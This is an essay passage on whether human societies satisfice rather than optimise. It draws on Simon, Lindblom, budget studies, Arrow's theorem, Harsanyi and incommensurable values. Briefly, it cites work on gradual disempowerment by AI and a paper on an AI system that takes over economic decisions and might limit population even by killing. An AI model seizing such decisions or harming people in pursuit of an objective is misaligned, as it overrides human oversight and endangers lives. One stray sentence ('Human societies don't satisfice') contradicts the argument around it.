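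We can test the claim that sellers optimise if we measure the cost of an offer separately, or change the circumstances and watch what sellers do. If offers came to range from €150,000 to €350,000, with the same average and the same cost of €2,000 each, the best stopping price would rise from €280,000 to about €322,000, because a wider spread makes waiting more worthwhile. A maximiser who heard about the change would raise their stopping price at once. The neighbour who wants a flat by the sea would still take €280,000, at least until a run of high offers made that price seem too low. If the range stayed the same but each offer cost €8,000, the maximiser would lower their stopping price to €260,000. Simon's account of how aspirations adjust gives no figure for either case, so it is harder to refute than the theory that sellers optimise.

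A cleaner test is how sellers respond to bad luck. About one seller in nine will get ten offers in a row below €280,000. A maximiser who knows the distribution learns nothing from those offers about the next one, and so keeps the same stopping price. *Applications* shows that such a seller would never go back to an offer already refused, even if the buyer were still willing. A satisficer's standard tends to fall after ten failures, so an offer that was too low in March may be acceptable by June. The test works only on people who know the odds, as laboratory subjects can, because someone still learning them may reasonably conclude from ten low offers that the house is worth less than they thought.

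The subjects in Caplin, Dean and Martin's experiment changed their standards with the task, which is consistent with both accounts. To decide between them, we have to check whether the standards move in the same direction as the optimum, and by the same amount.

### Knowingly choosing the worse option

In the cases so far, the satisficer would have taken the best option if there had been no search costs. But suppose the seller has two offers at the same time, one of €280,000 and one of €290,000, on the same terms. The seller likes both buyers equally well and takes the €280,000 because it is enough. Search costs can't explain that choice, since the seller had already found the better offer.

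Slote, in *Beyond Optimizing*, a book about practical reason, argues that choices of this kind can be rational. He uses everyday examples to show that people's ordinary idea of good sense is more complex than getting as much good for oneself as possible, and he thinks the usual arguments for maximising don't support it well enough. A critic may reply that the seller must value something else, such as modesty or a simple life, so the lower offer is really the better one. That may be true of many sellers, but a critic who insists it must be true of all of them, whatever reasons they give, is again calling every choice a maximising one.

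The moral version of the question is about other people's good. Standard consequentialism requires whichever act has the best results, which might oblige people to give up nearly everything they have for strangers. Satisficing consequentialism requires only results that are good enough. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulates several versions and objects that all of them permit people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. If saving four of five drowning swimmers counts as good enough, a bystander who holds back a lifeguard who would otherwise save all five, and lets go once one has drowned, has still brought about a good enough result. Bradley argues that taking account of how much people would have to sacrifice doesn't solve the problem.

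Other philosophers have tried to repair it. Rogers (2010), in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, defends, with qualifications, a version that he believes meets Bradley's criteria. Chappell (2017) applies the idea of "good enough" to what morality can demand of people, who must do as much good as they can within a limit on the burden they have to accept. The bystander is then in the wrong, because leaving the lifeguard alone is no burden and saves a life. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, remains unconvinced. Even if Chappell's repair works, it concedes a lot to Bradley, because being good enough no longer justifies a worse outcome on its own.

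It therefore matters whether satisficing is someone's method or their goal. People who satisfice as a method use a good-enough rule because they can't find the best option or because finding it would take too much time, effort or money. They would still accept an extra €10,000 if it came with no conditions. People whose goal is to have enough might turn it down, because they don't want more than that.

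Satisficing is hard to defend as a goal for a society. A health minister might reject a treatment that would save more lives without making anyone worse off, on the grounds that death rates already met the target. Few people would accept that reason. But the argument against optimising a society only has to show that there is a good reason to use satisficing as a method.

Search costs are a weak reason to satisfice, because they can fall. By that reasoning, a house-seller who could get offers for €2 each should hold out for more than €299,000, and a government with enough computing power should keep raising its targets until almost nothing was left to gain. An incomplete measure of welfare is a stronger reason, because the harm it can do grows as search gets easier.

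## Whether human societies satisfice

A society isn't a single chooser like someone selling a house, so premise 1, that human societies satisfice, could mean several things:

- The people and organisations inside a society satisfice.
- Its laws and institutions set minimum standards and limits, instead of telling anyone to get as much of something as possible.
- The society as a whole keeps whatever practices work well enough for it to survive.

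Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. For example, every firm in a country could satisfice while its parliament ordered officials to maximise growth. Conversely, everyone in a country could be a maximiser even if its constitution consisted only of limits.

### Firms with several goals

The fullest account of satisficing organisations is *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March. They treated a large firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and suppliers who want different things and bargain over goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Each goal is a level to reach rather than a quantity to maximise.

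In a bicycle company, for example, the sales manager wants many models ready to ship, the production manager wants long runs of one model, and the finance manager wants little money tied up in stock. In Cyert and March's account, each department pursues its own goal, and the firm looks for decisions that all of them can accept. Nobody calculates how much profit a day's faster delivery brings in and what each extra bicycle in the warehouse costs, as a maximising firm would. The goals still conflict, but the conflict stays manageable because managers attend to them at different times. The firm builds up stock in spring, when customers complain about late deliveries, and runs it down again in autumn, when the bank complains about debt.

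Managers start looking for something new when they miss a target, and stop when they find something that puts it back within reach. They look first near the symptom and near what they already do, so when sales fall they try new advertising before they design a new bicycle. A firm that meets all its targets may pay higher wages than it has to, or charge less than it could. Cyert and March called this surplus organisational slack, and the firm can cut it in a bad year.

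In his Nobel lecture, Simon described related evidence from a 1958 study in which he and Dearborn compared how executives had read the same business case. Sales and accounting executives mostly thought the company had a sales problem, while manufacturing executives thought its problem was internal organisation. Managers who can't agree on what is wrong are unlikely to be maximising a shared objective.

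Cyert and March also tested their approach on actual decisions. In one department of a large store, they found that the buyer set prices by dividing an item's cost by 0.6 and moving to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so something that cost $3 sold for $4.95. This rule gave the exact price of 188 items out of 197. That shows the buyer followed a rule, but we can't tell whether the rule was merely adequate or excellent without knowing how customers responded to prices. Its 40 per cent margin would maximise profit, for example, if a 1 per cent rise in price lost the store about 2.5 per cent of its sales.

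### Muddling through

Public agencies have an even harder time agreeing on one objective. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagines an administrator responsible for inflation policy. The administrator could start by listing every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth how much of another. The administrator would then list every possible policy, from strict central control with no markets to no public controls at all, and find the one that does best. Alternatively, the administrator could aim to keep prices level, allow for one or two other goals such as full employment, and ignore everything else for the moment.

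Lindblom called the comprehensive approach the root method because it starts from fundamentals every time. The branch method, or muddling through, builds on current policy and compares a few options that differ from it only slightly. *Muddling Through*, a set of University of Utah teaching notes, adds that officials using the root method settle their objectives before they analyse policies, while those using the branch method do both together. An official may not know how much inflation is worth accepting to save 50,000 jobs until they have to choose between two actual policies.

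Officials can agree on a policy without sharing the same reasons or a common ranking of outcomes. Lindblom's example was old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals wanted to extend it because they favoured welfare programmes, and conservatives because they hoped it would reduce union demands for private pensions.

An official who ignores most values may badly harm them. *Assessing incrementalism* explains Lindblom's answer, which was that every important interest has a watchdog. If the administrator forgets small savers, a bank or a member of parliament will object, and the policy will change. Lindblom thought that many people and organisations with partial views, adjusting to one another, often protect a society's values better than one office that tries to consider everything.

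Bendor, in *Incrementalism*, concludes that Lindblom's critique of the root method still holds. Lindblom's full alternative has almost disappeared, but its individual rules of thumb are widely used, often in combination with optimisation. An agency might satisfice by considering only three small changes to a bus network, then optimise by using a computer to find the best timetable for each.

### What budgets show

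Budgets are a good place to test these ideas, because governments record them every year. In *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966), Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky studied 56 non-defence agencies of the US government from 1947 to 1963. Their simplest pair of equations was

request this year = β × last year's appropriation + a random amount

appropriation this year = α × this year's request + a random amount

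If β is 1.10 and α is 0.95, the agency asks for 10 per cent more than it got last year, Congress grants 95 per cent of the request, and the budget grows by 4.5 per cent a year. The equations have no term for whether a dollar would do more good in another agency. Equations like these fitted the data closely, with correlations above 0.9 for most agencies, although α and β sometimes shifted.

Correlations that high can arise even if Congress follows no steady rule. Suppose it cuts each request by a random amount between nothing and 20 per cent, and the requests range evenly from $100 million to $300 million over the years. The correlation between requests and appropriations will still be about 0.97, because bigger requests lead to bigger appropriations. Totals can also hide large changes within a budget. In the Danish budget for 1986, the median change across programmes was only 1.4 per cent,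 but energy and environment lost more than 20 per cent and the foreign affairs and justice ministries gained 13 per cent (Breunig, 2006).

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, therefore looked at the whole spread of changes. If policy P moves by small adjustments, then

(Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁)/Pₜ₋₁ = k + vₜ

where k is steady growth and vₜ is random. In the United States, k has been about 4 per cent a year since 1947. Each random part adds up many separate influences, and by the central limit theorem such sums tend to follow a bell curve. The yearly percentage changes should then form a bell curve centred on 4 per cent.

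Human societies don't satisfice. Jones and Baumgartner examined inflation-adjusted changes in US budget categories from 1947 to 2003 and found more very small changes, fewer moderate ones and far more large ones than a normal distribution would have. A few extreme increases raised the standard deviation of the raw figures to 343 percentage points, compared with about 35 when the extremes are grouped together. Studies of British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and Texas school districts found a similar distribution.

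In Jones and Baumgartner's explanation, governments receive far more information than they can use and ignore most of it until something forces them to look. US policymakers, for example, had plenty of signs of trouble at Abu Ghraib in Iraq before newspapers published photographs of prisoner abuse there, but treated them as irrelevant. A government that overlooks small signals therefore makes hardly any changes for years and then a big one.

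They also claim that any bell curve of policy changes must come from incremental decisions, but their model contradicts this. An official who kept a weighted index of many indicators and changed the budget in proportion to it would also produce a bell curve. The actual pattern therefore counts against both the view that government changes policy in small steps and the view that it responds smoothly to all the evidence.

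Some of the pattern may have more ordinary causes. A war can justify doubling a budget, however carefully officials watch the indicators. Pooling different programmes can also create fat tails, meaning an excess of extreme changes. If changes follow a bell curve in each half of the programmes, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in one half and 45 in the other, the combined distribution has a kurtosis (a common measure of fat tails) of 5.9, compared with 3 for a bell curve. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014) nonetheless reports that the finding of fat tails is highly robust.

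The exact form of the tails is less certain. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) proposed that budgets in many countries follow one law, with coefficients that vary with each country's formal institutions. Poliscidata's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises a later warning against reading such laws into budget data. Two of the warning's three authors had also worked on the 2009 paper. Workman and Thomas (2024) describe the continuing debate over how to measure the tails.

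Satisficing officials can produce fat tails, so this evidence does not rule out satisficing, though it does rule out a government that only takes small steps. In 1980 the political scientist John Padgett modelled officials who start from last year's figure, consider one change after another, and take the first acceptable one. In a simplified version, the official considers a change of 1 per cent, then 2 per cent, then 3 per cent, and so on, and each has a one-in-five chance of being acceptable. The official stops at 5 per cent on average. The change exceeds 20 per cent if the official rejects the first 20 options, which has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1 in 87. Under a bell curve with the same average size of change, a change that large would happen only about once in 700 times.

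Thompson, Hand and Dothan credit this line of research, which runs from Simon and Lindblom to Padgett, with remarkable success in explaining the spending of departments and programmes. That success is fairly strong evidence that organisations satisfice, as long as satisficing doesn't have to mean slow change. How well they satisfice probably depends on the information they receive. Rey and Epp (2015) found that budget changes in Brazil became modestly less extreme with the transition to democracy, and suggest that a democracy can process more information. This is only one country, but the result is what we would expect from Lindblom's account of watchdogs.

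### Laws that set a minimum

Safety law seems to be the clearest evidence that societies aim for good enough. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency lowered the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 micrograms per litre to 10. Water with 9 micrograms passes, and a water company gains no legal benefit from reducing the level to 2, although the water would probably be safer. This pass-or-fail test is much like the one Simon applied to offers for a house.

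The agency chose the number 10 quite differently. Because arsenic causes cancer, the agency's health goal was zero. It judged that large water systems could feasibly reach 3, which would normally have become the legal limit. But a 1996 amendment allowed a looser limit if the benefits of the strict one didn't justify its costs. The agency compared the costs and benefits of several limits and settled on 10. The threshold the company has to meet therefore came from something close to optimisation.

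US presidents have asked for optimisation more directly. In 1993 Bill Clinton signed an executive order directing agencies to choose the regulatory approach that maximises net benefits, unless a statute required something else. The benefits included equity, and the order acknowledged that some benefits are hard to quantify. Officials were supposed to look for the best rule, even if that rule set a minimum standard.

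Some basic rights fit premise 1 better. The European Convention on Human Rights bans torture without exception, even in wartime, so a court doesn't weigh the prisoner's suffering against what an interrogation might achieve. Nor can a government make up for torture by doing well on something else.

We can't infer from a limit how people behave within it. A water company minimising its costs will treat its water until the arsenic is safely under 10 micrograms and then stop, just as a city minimising its transport bill will run the fewest buses that its limit on waiting times allows. A society may need so many limits because it has so many maximisers. Limits can also drive public spending. Jones and Baumgartner point out that governments fund many programmes by formulas that include the number of people in the target group or a poverty-level floor, so spending can grow without anyone choosing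 a new total.

Much of the law consists of minimum standards and limits, but this is weak evidence that societies don't optimise. Officials may have chosen the limits by optimising, and companies may be optimising within them.

### Whether competition makes satisficers maximise

A well-known reply from economists to studies of how firms decide is that it doesn't matter whether managers try to maximise profit, because firms that stray too far from the maximum will lose money and close. The surviving firms will behave as if they had maximised.

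In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian gave an early version of the argument that economists can treat people as optimisers even if they don't work out the best choice. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one road. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where travellers will still be driving a day later, even though none of them worked it out. Milton Friedman took the idea further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). We can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player calculates angles and forces, though the player may know no physics. Friedman thought economists could treat firms in the same way, because a theory should be judged by its predictions rather than by the realism of its assumptions.

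Alchian's petrol station example supports a weaker conclusion than Friedman's, because the travellers need a road with enough petrol, which may not be the shortest road. Alchian wrote that firms survive by making positive profits, not maximum profits. Simon reached the same condition through a different argument. An organisation lasts as long as it gives its workers, investors, customers and suppliers enough to make them stay, and they can bargain over any surplus. Fierce competition can shrink that surplus until only the best firms cover their costs, so that survival requires something close to maximising profits, whereas a monopoly can fall further short of the maximum and still survive.

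Competition can also take a very long time to displace satisficers. If one group of firms grows by 5 per cent a year because it maximises, and another that starts at the same size grows by 4 per cent because it satisfices, the maximisers have only 55 per cent of the market after 20 years and 72 per cent after a century. If new technology changes which methods are best every ten years, competition may never have time to eliminate firms that use worse ones. The economist Chad Syverson reported in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) that even within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, a plant near the top gets about twice as much output from the same inputs as one near the bottom.

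Simon found similar evidence in firms' inventories. American firms seem to have cut their average stocks considerably after adopting formal procedures for deciding when to reorder and how much. If competition had already pushed them to the optimum, the new procedures would have reduced stocks very little.

Simon also argued that aggregate data can be explained without assuming that people maximise. For example, economists fit the Cobb-Douglas production function, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, to an economy's output, where L is labour and K is capital. If firms maximise profit in competitive markets, the exponent a should equal labour's share of income, and it roughly does. But the same result can follow from bookkeeping, because the value of output equals what goes to labour plus what goes to capital. If labour receives 60 per cent, and wages and returns to capital hold steady, 1 per cent more labour raises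 the recorded value of output by 0.6 per cent, however firms make their decisions. Data on firms' costs also count against the classical theory. Stable competition requires a firm's unit costs to rise once it gets big enough, but in many industries they stay flat or keep falling.

Friedman might answer that economists need only a simple theory that predicts well enough. Simon replied that economists who insist that businesspeople maximise are themselves satisficing when they judge their theories this way. He added that a law of falling bodies that assumes no air resistance works when air resistance is small, which is when the assumption is nearly true. Economists can also watch managers make decisions, so they don't have to rely on aggregates.

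Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) models firms that follow routines and look for new techniques only when profits fall below a target. Profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones shrink. In one simulation, this produced economy-wide figures for output, capital, labour and wages that resembled American data for 1909 to 1949 and fitted a Cobb-Douglas function well, although no firm maximised anything. The simulation shows that an economist can model competition and get realistic results without assuming that firms maximise, though it doesn't show that real firms work this way.

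The claim about organisations mostly holds despite this objection. Even where competition forces firms to maximise profit, it doesn't follow that their society is maximising its welfare.

### Practices that spread

Competition also affects customs and beliefs, where its direction matters more than whether it reaches an optimum. Suppose all the shops in a town close on Sundays. One shop then opens and takes customers from the others, so they open too. Total sales end up roughly where they were, since people in the town have no more money to spend, but everyone in the trade now works on Sundays. Some customers will like the change, but nobody chose this outcome, and each shopkeeper might vote against it.

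*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how some cultural practices spread because they help the people who adopt them, as money and ways of settling disputes do, while others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion. In the past, every practice needed people to carry it on, which limited the harm it could do. A community whose customs badly undermined it tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the customs disappeared with it.

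Competition between communities is a weak safeguard for people's welfare. It removes customs that make a community fail, but a custom that makes people miserable may still spread if it strengthens their army. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with natural selection, which often supports animals' welfare, but only because healthy animals leave more offspring. They add that people, unlike genes, can criticise their customs and teach their children different ones. Their main worry is that AI could weaken the safeguard that competition provides, because practices might one day spread without depending on the survival of human communities.

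The claim that a society keeps whatever works well enough is nearly true by definition, because any society that still exists must have had practices good enough for it to last until now. The claim therefore predicts very little. It also stretches Simon's word "satisficing", because when a custom dies out along with the people who followed it, nobody has set a standard or stopped searching. Wolpert and Harper (2024), in *The computational power of a human society*, model a society as running the instructions it uses to propagate itself into the future, and stress that a more complex society isn't intrinsically a better one.

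Selection can push a society in the same direction for centuries, towards whatever spreads. A commenter on *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that selection is a kind of optimisation, since evolution has a fitness function just as an economist's chooser has a utility function. But selection isn't optimisation in the strict sense, because it works only on the variants that exist and may never produce the best one.

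Hanson's essay also suggests how people can look like both maximisers and non-maximisers. Someone planning a trip may search for the fastest route, but they get their wish to save time and the rules about where they may drive from their culture. People optimise for goals that they inherited and mostly never compared with other goals. Hanson thinks modern goals have become more abstract, so they are harder to copy accurately and more likely to drift in harmful directions. One reader objects that people in 1500 would have been horrified by women voting, so what looks like harmful drift may be progress.

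If this is right, a society that chooses not to optimise may still be under strong selection for things that nobody wants. A deliberate policy, such as a law on Sunday trading, may be the only way to resist that selection.

### Inertia, injustice and mixed scanning

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror accused Lindblom of justifying inertia. In *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964), Dror argued that small changes are a sound method only if current policies are broadly satisfactory, and if both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same from year to year. The first condition does not hold for people whom current policy treats badly. The other two fail when a new disease or weapon appears.

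Small steps can add up, as Lindblom's defenders say. A budget that grows by 4 per cent a year is nine times as big after 56 years. But the steps have to keep going in the same direction, and they need something to start from, since percentage growth can't create a budget where none exists.

Lindblom's watchdogs don't solve this. When the essay came out in 1959, officials across the American South prevented most Black citizens from voting, so politicians had little reason to watch over their interests. In Mississippi, fewer than 7 per cent of eligible Black adults were registered to vote in 1964. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, and by 1967 about 60 per cent were registered. This one large change in the law achieved much more than a century of mutual adjustment had. Lindblom later became more critical of mutual adjustment, and *Politics and Markets* (1977) argues that business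 has a privileged position in it.

In *Mixed-Scanning* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise in which a government would survey its options broadly from time to time, make a few fundamental decisions, and then work out the details in small steps. Etzioni compared this to watching the weather with two cameras, one that covers the whole sky in little detail and another that zooms in on whatever looks important. Etzioni thought governments already worked this way to some extent. US defence spending roughly doubled as a share of national output at the start of the Korean War, then changed much less from year to year, so the small decisions were made within a large one. Budgets with many tiny changes and a few huge ones are consistent with mixed scanning, but Jones and Baumgartner's account suggests that the huge changes often come when a crisis draws attention, rather than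 after a deliberate survey of the options.

Mixed scanning has no rule for how often to use the wide camera, or for how to recognise something important in a blurry picture. A government has to use its judgement for both, for the same reason that nobody can calculate exactly how long to think about a decision.

Premise 1 is most defensible as a claim about how people and organisations decide. Read that way, it gives some support to satisficing as a practical method, but none to the standards they use. Dror's charge of inertia applies to those who judge every option by its distance from current policy, which satisficing doesn't require. A minimum standard can require large changes, as the Voting Rights Act did in Mississippi, where almost nothing about existing policy met the standard it set.

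## Whether a society's welfare can be written as one objective

Congress could pass the Voting Rights Act without deciding how much a vote is worth compared with a road or a school. An optimiser has to make such comparisons, because its objective must score every possible state of the society. Premise 2 holds that no single fixed objective can capture a society's welfare, and the best-known argument for it is a theorem about voting.

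### Combining people's rankings

Suppose that a city has money for one large project, and its residents fall into three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hospital | School | Park |
| B | School | Park | Hospital |
| C | Park | Hospital | School |

A city can build a hospital, a school or a park, and its residents fall into three equal groups, A, B and C. Groups A and C prefer the hospital to the school, A and B prefer the school to the park, and B and C prefer the park to the hospital. Whichever the city builds, two-thirds of its residents would have preferred the same alternative. No objective function can rank all three pairs as the majorities do, because it would have to score the hospital above the school, the school above the park, and the park above the hospital. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described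 such cycles in 1785.

Other voting rules avoid cycles, but their ranking of two options can depend on how voters rank a third. Under the Borda count, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. If three councillors rank hospital, school, park and two rank school, park, hospital, the school beats the hospital by 7 points to 6. If the two councillors then decide that they like the park least, the hospital gains two points and wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether the hospital is better than the school.

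In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such rule has a serious flaw. The theorem applies when there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two, who each rank all the options. The rule has to turn their rankings into a ranking for society that is complete, meaning that it compares every pair, and transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z. The standard version, from the 1963 edition, has four conditions:

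- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** society's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x and y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever everyone else wants.

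No rule meets all four. Majority voting fails to give a transitive ranking, and the Borda count breaks independence.

The cycle also shows how the proof works. A group is decisive if society prefers x to y whenever all the group's members do. The whole population is decisive by the Pareto condition. Suppose we split any decisive group into A and B, call everyone else C, and give them the rankings in the table. A and B both prefer the school to the park, so society must too. If society also prefers the hospital to the park, it follows A's preference on that pair against everyone else's. If it doesn't, it ranks the park at least as high as the hospital and the school above the park. It therefore prefers the school to the hospital, following B's preference against everyone else's. Arrow showed that a group whose preference prevails in this way on one pair is decisive for every pair. Any decisive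 group of two or more people therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive person, a dictator.

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* overstates the theorem in concluding that there is no logically coherent way to define society's best interest that is fair, consistent and non-dictatorial. Arrow's result is about rules that must handle every combination of rankings, and many combinations cause no trouble. If the city is deciding only how much to spend on parks, and each resident likes an amount less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting gives a consistent ranking (with an odd number of voters), and the middle favourite wins. The paper also cites wars and colonialism as evidence that humanity has no coherent objective. They show that people pursue conflicting aims, but a historian can still judge that colonialism did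 more harm than good.

### Adding up welfare

Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. The table would look the same if group A barely cared which project the city chose while group B desperately needed a school.

John Harsanyi, another economist, also used the strength of people's preferences in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), measuring it by their choices among gambles. Suppose that someone in group A is indifferent between getting the school for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the hospital and a 20 per cent chance of the park. If the hospital scores 10 for this person and the park 0, the school must score 8.

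Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences among gambles follow the standard rules of expected utility, that society's preferences follow them too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. He proved that society's score for any option must then be a weighted sum of its members' scores, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

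Giving the three groups some scores, with equal weights, breaks the cycle:

| Group | Hospital | School | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 18 | 13 |

The school wins. But if group C's scores counted double, the totals would be 18, 18 and 23, and the park would win. The choices B's members make between gambles show how much they care about schools compared with parks, but not how much they care compared with C's members. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so to set them somebody has to compare one person's welfare with another's.

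Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that this comparison avoids Arrow's result, while measuring the strength of each person's preferences separately does not. A planner who can compare how well off different people are can rank policies by how the worst-off person fares, and one who can compare people's gains and losses can add them up. Rough comparisons may be enough. In Sen's example of Nero watching Rome burn, we can judge that the Romans lost more than Nero gained without knowing exactly how to weigh his gains against their losses. In the city, the school has the highest total as long as C's weight is less than one and a half times that of the other groups.

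Harsanyi's assumptions have critics too. If two equally ill patients need the only dose of a drug, and their welfare has equal weight, his formula gives a coin toss the same score as handing the dose to whichever patient the doctor likes better. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society may reasonably prefer the coin toss because it gives both patients a chance. Sen also doubted that numbers derived from people's choices between gambles measure their welfare. Even if these objections are right, a utilitarian who compares different people's welfare still has an objective, although a weighted sum may be the wrong one.

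Even people who accept comparisons of welfare disagree about what to do with them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares the welfare functions that an AI system might maximise after taking over economic decisions. One is total welfare, so a larger population can make up for a lower standard of living. Another is average welfare, regardless of population size.

Maximising total welfare and maximising average welfare can lead to very different population sizes. Suppose an economy can support 1,000 people at a level where life is only just worth living, and each person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their consumption, measured as a multiple of that level. If N people share the economy's output equally, total welfare is N × ln(1,000/N). This is highest with about 368 people, who each consume 2.7 times the minimum and have a welfare of 1, for a total of 368. Ten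 people could each consume 100 times the minimum and have a welfare of 4.6, but their total would be only 46. Average welfare is higher with ten people than with 368, and highest with only one.

Growiec and Prettner say that maximising total welfare leads to the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", a huge population whose lives are barely worth living. Maximising the total stops well short of that here, and how close it comes depends on how quickly extra consumption stops improving people's lives. They note that an AI system maximising average welfare might limit the population by anything from birth control to killing.

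The two rules agree when the population is fixed, so the dispute matters to a government setting family policy or a climate target for the next century, but not to a city choosing between a hospital and a school. Such a government also has to choose a discount rate, which reduces the weight of future welfare. At 1 per cent a year, welfare a century from now counts for 37 per cent as much as welfare today, and at 3 per cent, 5 per cent as much. Growiec and Prettner conclude that whatever parameters are chosen, some people would have chosen differently, and many people could fare badly as a result.

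### Values that resist comparison

A single person can also have trouble ranking options. Carissimo and Korecki imagine a shopper who can afford ten apples, five apples and five oranges, or one apple and nine oranges. The shopper can rule out four apples and five oranges, because five of each is better. Switching between the first three options always means giving up some of one fruit to get more of the other, so all three are undominated. The set of all undominated options is called the Pareto front. A computer can find the front, but someone has to decide how many apples an orange is worth before it can pick a point on it.

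For a society, that decision can be the most contentious part of the problem. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that choosing a point on the front means answering the question of fairness that an algorithm was supposed to answer. Some people think it fair for the law to treat northerners and southerners alike, and others think it fair for both groups to earn the same on average. If one region has worse schools and fewer jobs, equal treatment will probably leave its people poorer, and a policy that equalises earnings will have to favour them.

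An economist might reply that people reveal an exchange rate whenever they choose. Suppose one plan shortens hospital waits by ten weeks, and another shortens them by six and adds five hectares of park. A council that picks the second plan acts as if the park were worth at least as much as cutting waits by four more weeks. An analyst could estimate the council's objective from enough such choices.

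The philosopher Joseph Raz described a test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that challenges this reply. Suppose the council thinks neither plan is better than the other. If the plans were equal in value, cutting waits by one more day under the first plan would make it better. If the council still can't say which is better after that change, it didn't regard them as equal, and no pair of numbers represents its view. The council may have to build something anyway, but its choice then tells the analyst little about how it values parks and waiting times.

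An optimiser needs a ranking that someone can write down. A defender of complete rankings can argue that the two plans have a correct order the council doesn't know. That may be right, but the council still couldn't write that order down for an optimiser to use.

An incomplete ranking doesn't prevent a reasonable choice. Sen illustrated this with the old story of Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't decide between two haystacks. The ass doesn't need to rank them to know that eating either is better than starving. Similarly, a council can take any undominated plan, or set standards for waits and parkland, as the three friends did for their flat. But it can't claim to have calculated that its choice is the best.

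Kloumann and Tygert's more technical objection to a single score comes from statistics. Suppose a statistician has one noisy measurement of each of three unrelated quantities, with equally large errors. Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961 that the statistician can lower the expected total squared error by adjusting each estimate using all three measurements, whatever the true values are. Kloumann and Tygert find it bizarre that combining unrelated data should help. The adjustment improves only the total, and it can make an individual estimate worse. Someone who depends on that estimate may object even though the total error is expected to fall, as group A may object when the total in the city favours the school.

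### Impossible or only difficult

Carissimo and Korecki organise their case against optimising societies around several limits. The object limit is about the model, and the objective limit is about the goal. (They also describe a process limit, which arises when optimising changes the people or things it acts on.)

The object limit arises partly because models of society are much less accurate than models in physics, some of which match measurements to twelve decimal places. Social scientists often regard a correlation of 0.5 as strong, though it leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Some systems may also be computationally irreducible, meaning there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them step by step. A planner who simulates 50 years of such a society could miss something that first happens in year 51. More data may not solve the problem either. Carissimo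 and Korecki cite a proof that, for some kinds of function, data can be sufficient to learn a model but not to find the best option.

They don't claim that accurate models are impossible. They accept that if everything in the world is ultimately a computation, a perfect model of a society exists in principle and our models fall short for lack of knowledge and processing power, but they leave open whether everything is a computation. The object limit is about predicting what a policy will do, so it hardly bears on premise 2. A doctor can have the clear objective of keeping a patient alive without being able to predict what each drug will do. The object limit also affects a satisficing government, which has to predict whether its policies will meet its standards.

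Optimisation can find the option that scores best, but it can't determine what the score should measure, which is the objective limit. To find the best objective, a planner needs another objective to judge it by, and so on. The goal also has to be a quantity, and Carissimo and Korecki doubt that people can always quantify trust, friendship or love. When there are several goals, the planner ends up with a Pareto front, a set of options where doing better on one goal means doing worse on another. Carissimo and Korecki conclude that choosing among them is a moral process and not a computational one.

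This shows that the objective has to come from outside the calculation, but people can sometimes supply one. A council does so when it votes on how to divide its buses between busy routes and coverage. Even trust can be measured crudely, and researchers have for decades asked people in surveys whether they think most others can be trusted. The objective limit is therefore a difficulty whose seriousness depends on what the planner is trying to decide.

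In a trivial sense, an objective always exists. Kloumann and Tygert point out that a function can score whatever actually happens as 1 and everything else as 0, which makes any history optimal. A planner cannot use this function, because they would have to know the outcome before writing it down. A more reasonable version of premise 2 is that nobody can write a complete objective in advance.

### What a planner can know

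In the socialist calculation debate, which began in 1920, economists argued about how much a planner can know. Ludwig von Mises claimed that without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no market prices for them, so a planner couldn't tell whether it was cheaper to make a bridge from steel or concrete. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set prices itself. The board would lower the price of steel if it piled up in warehouses and raise the price if steel ran short.

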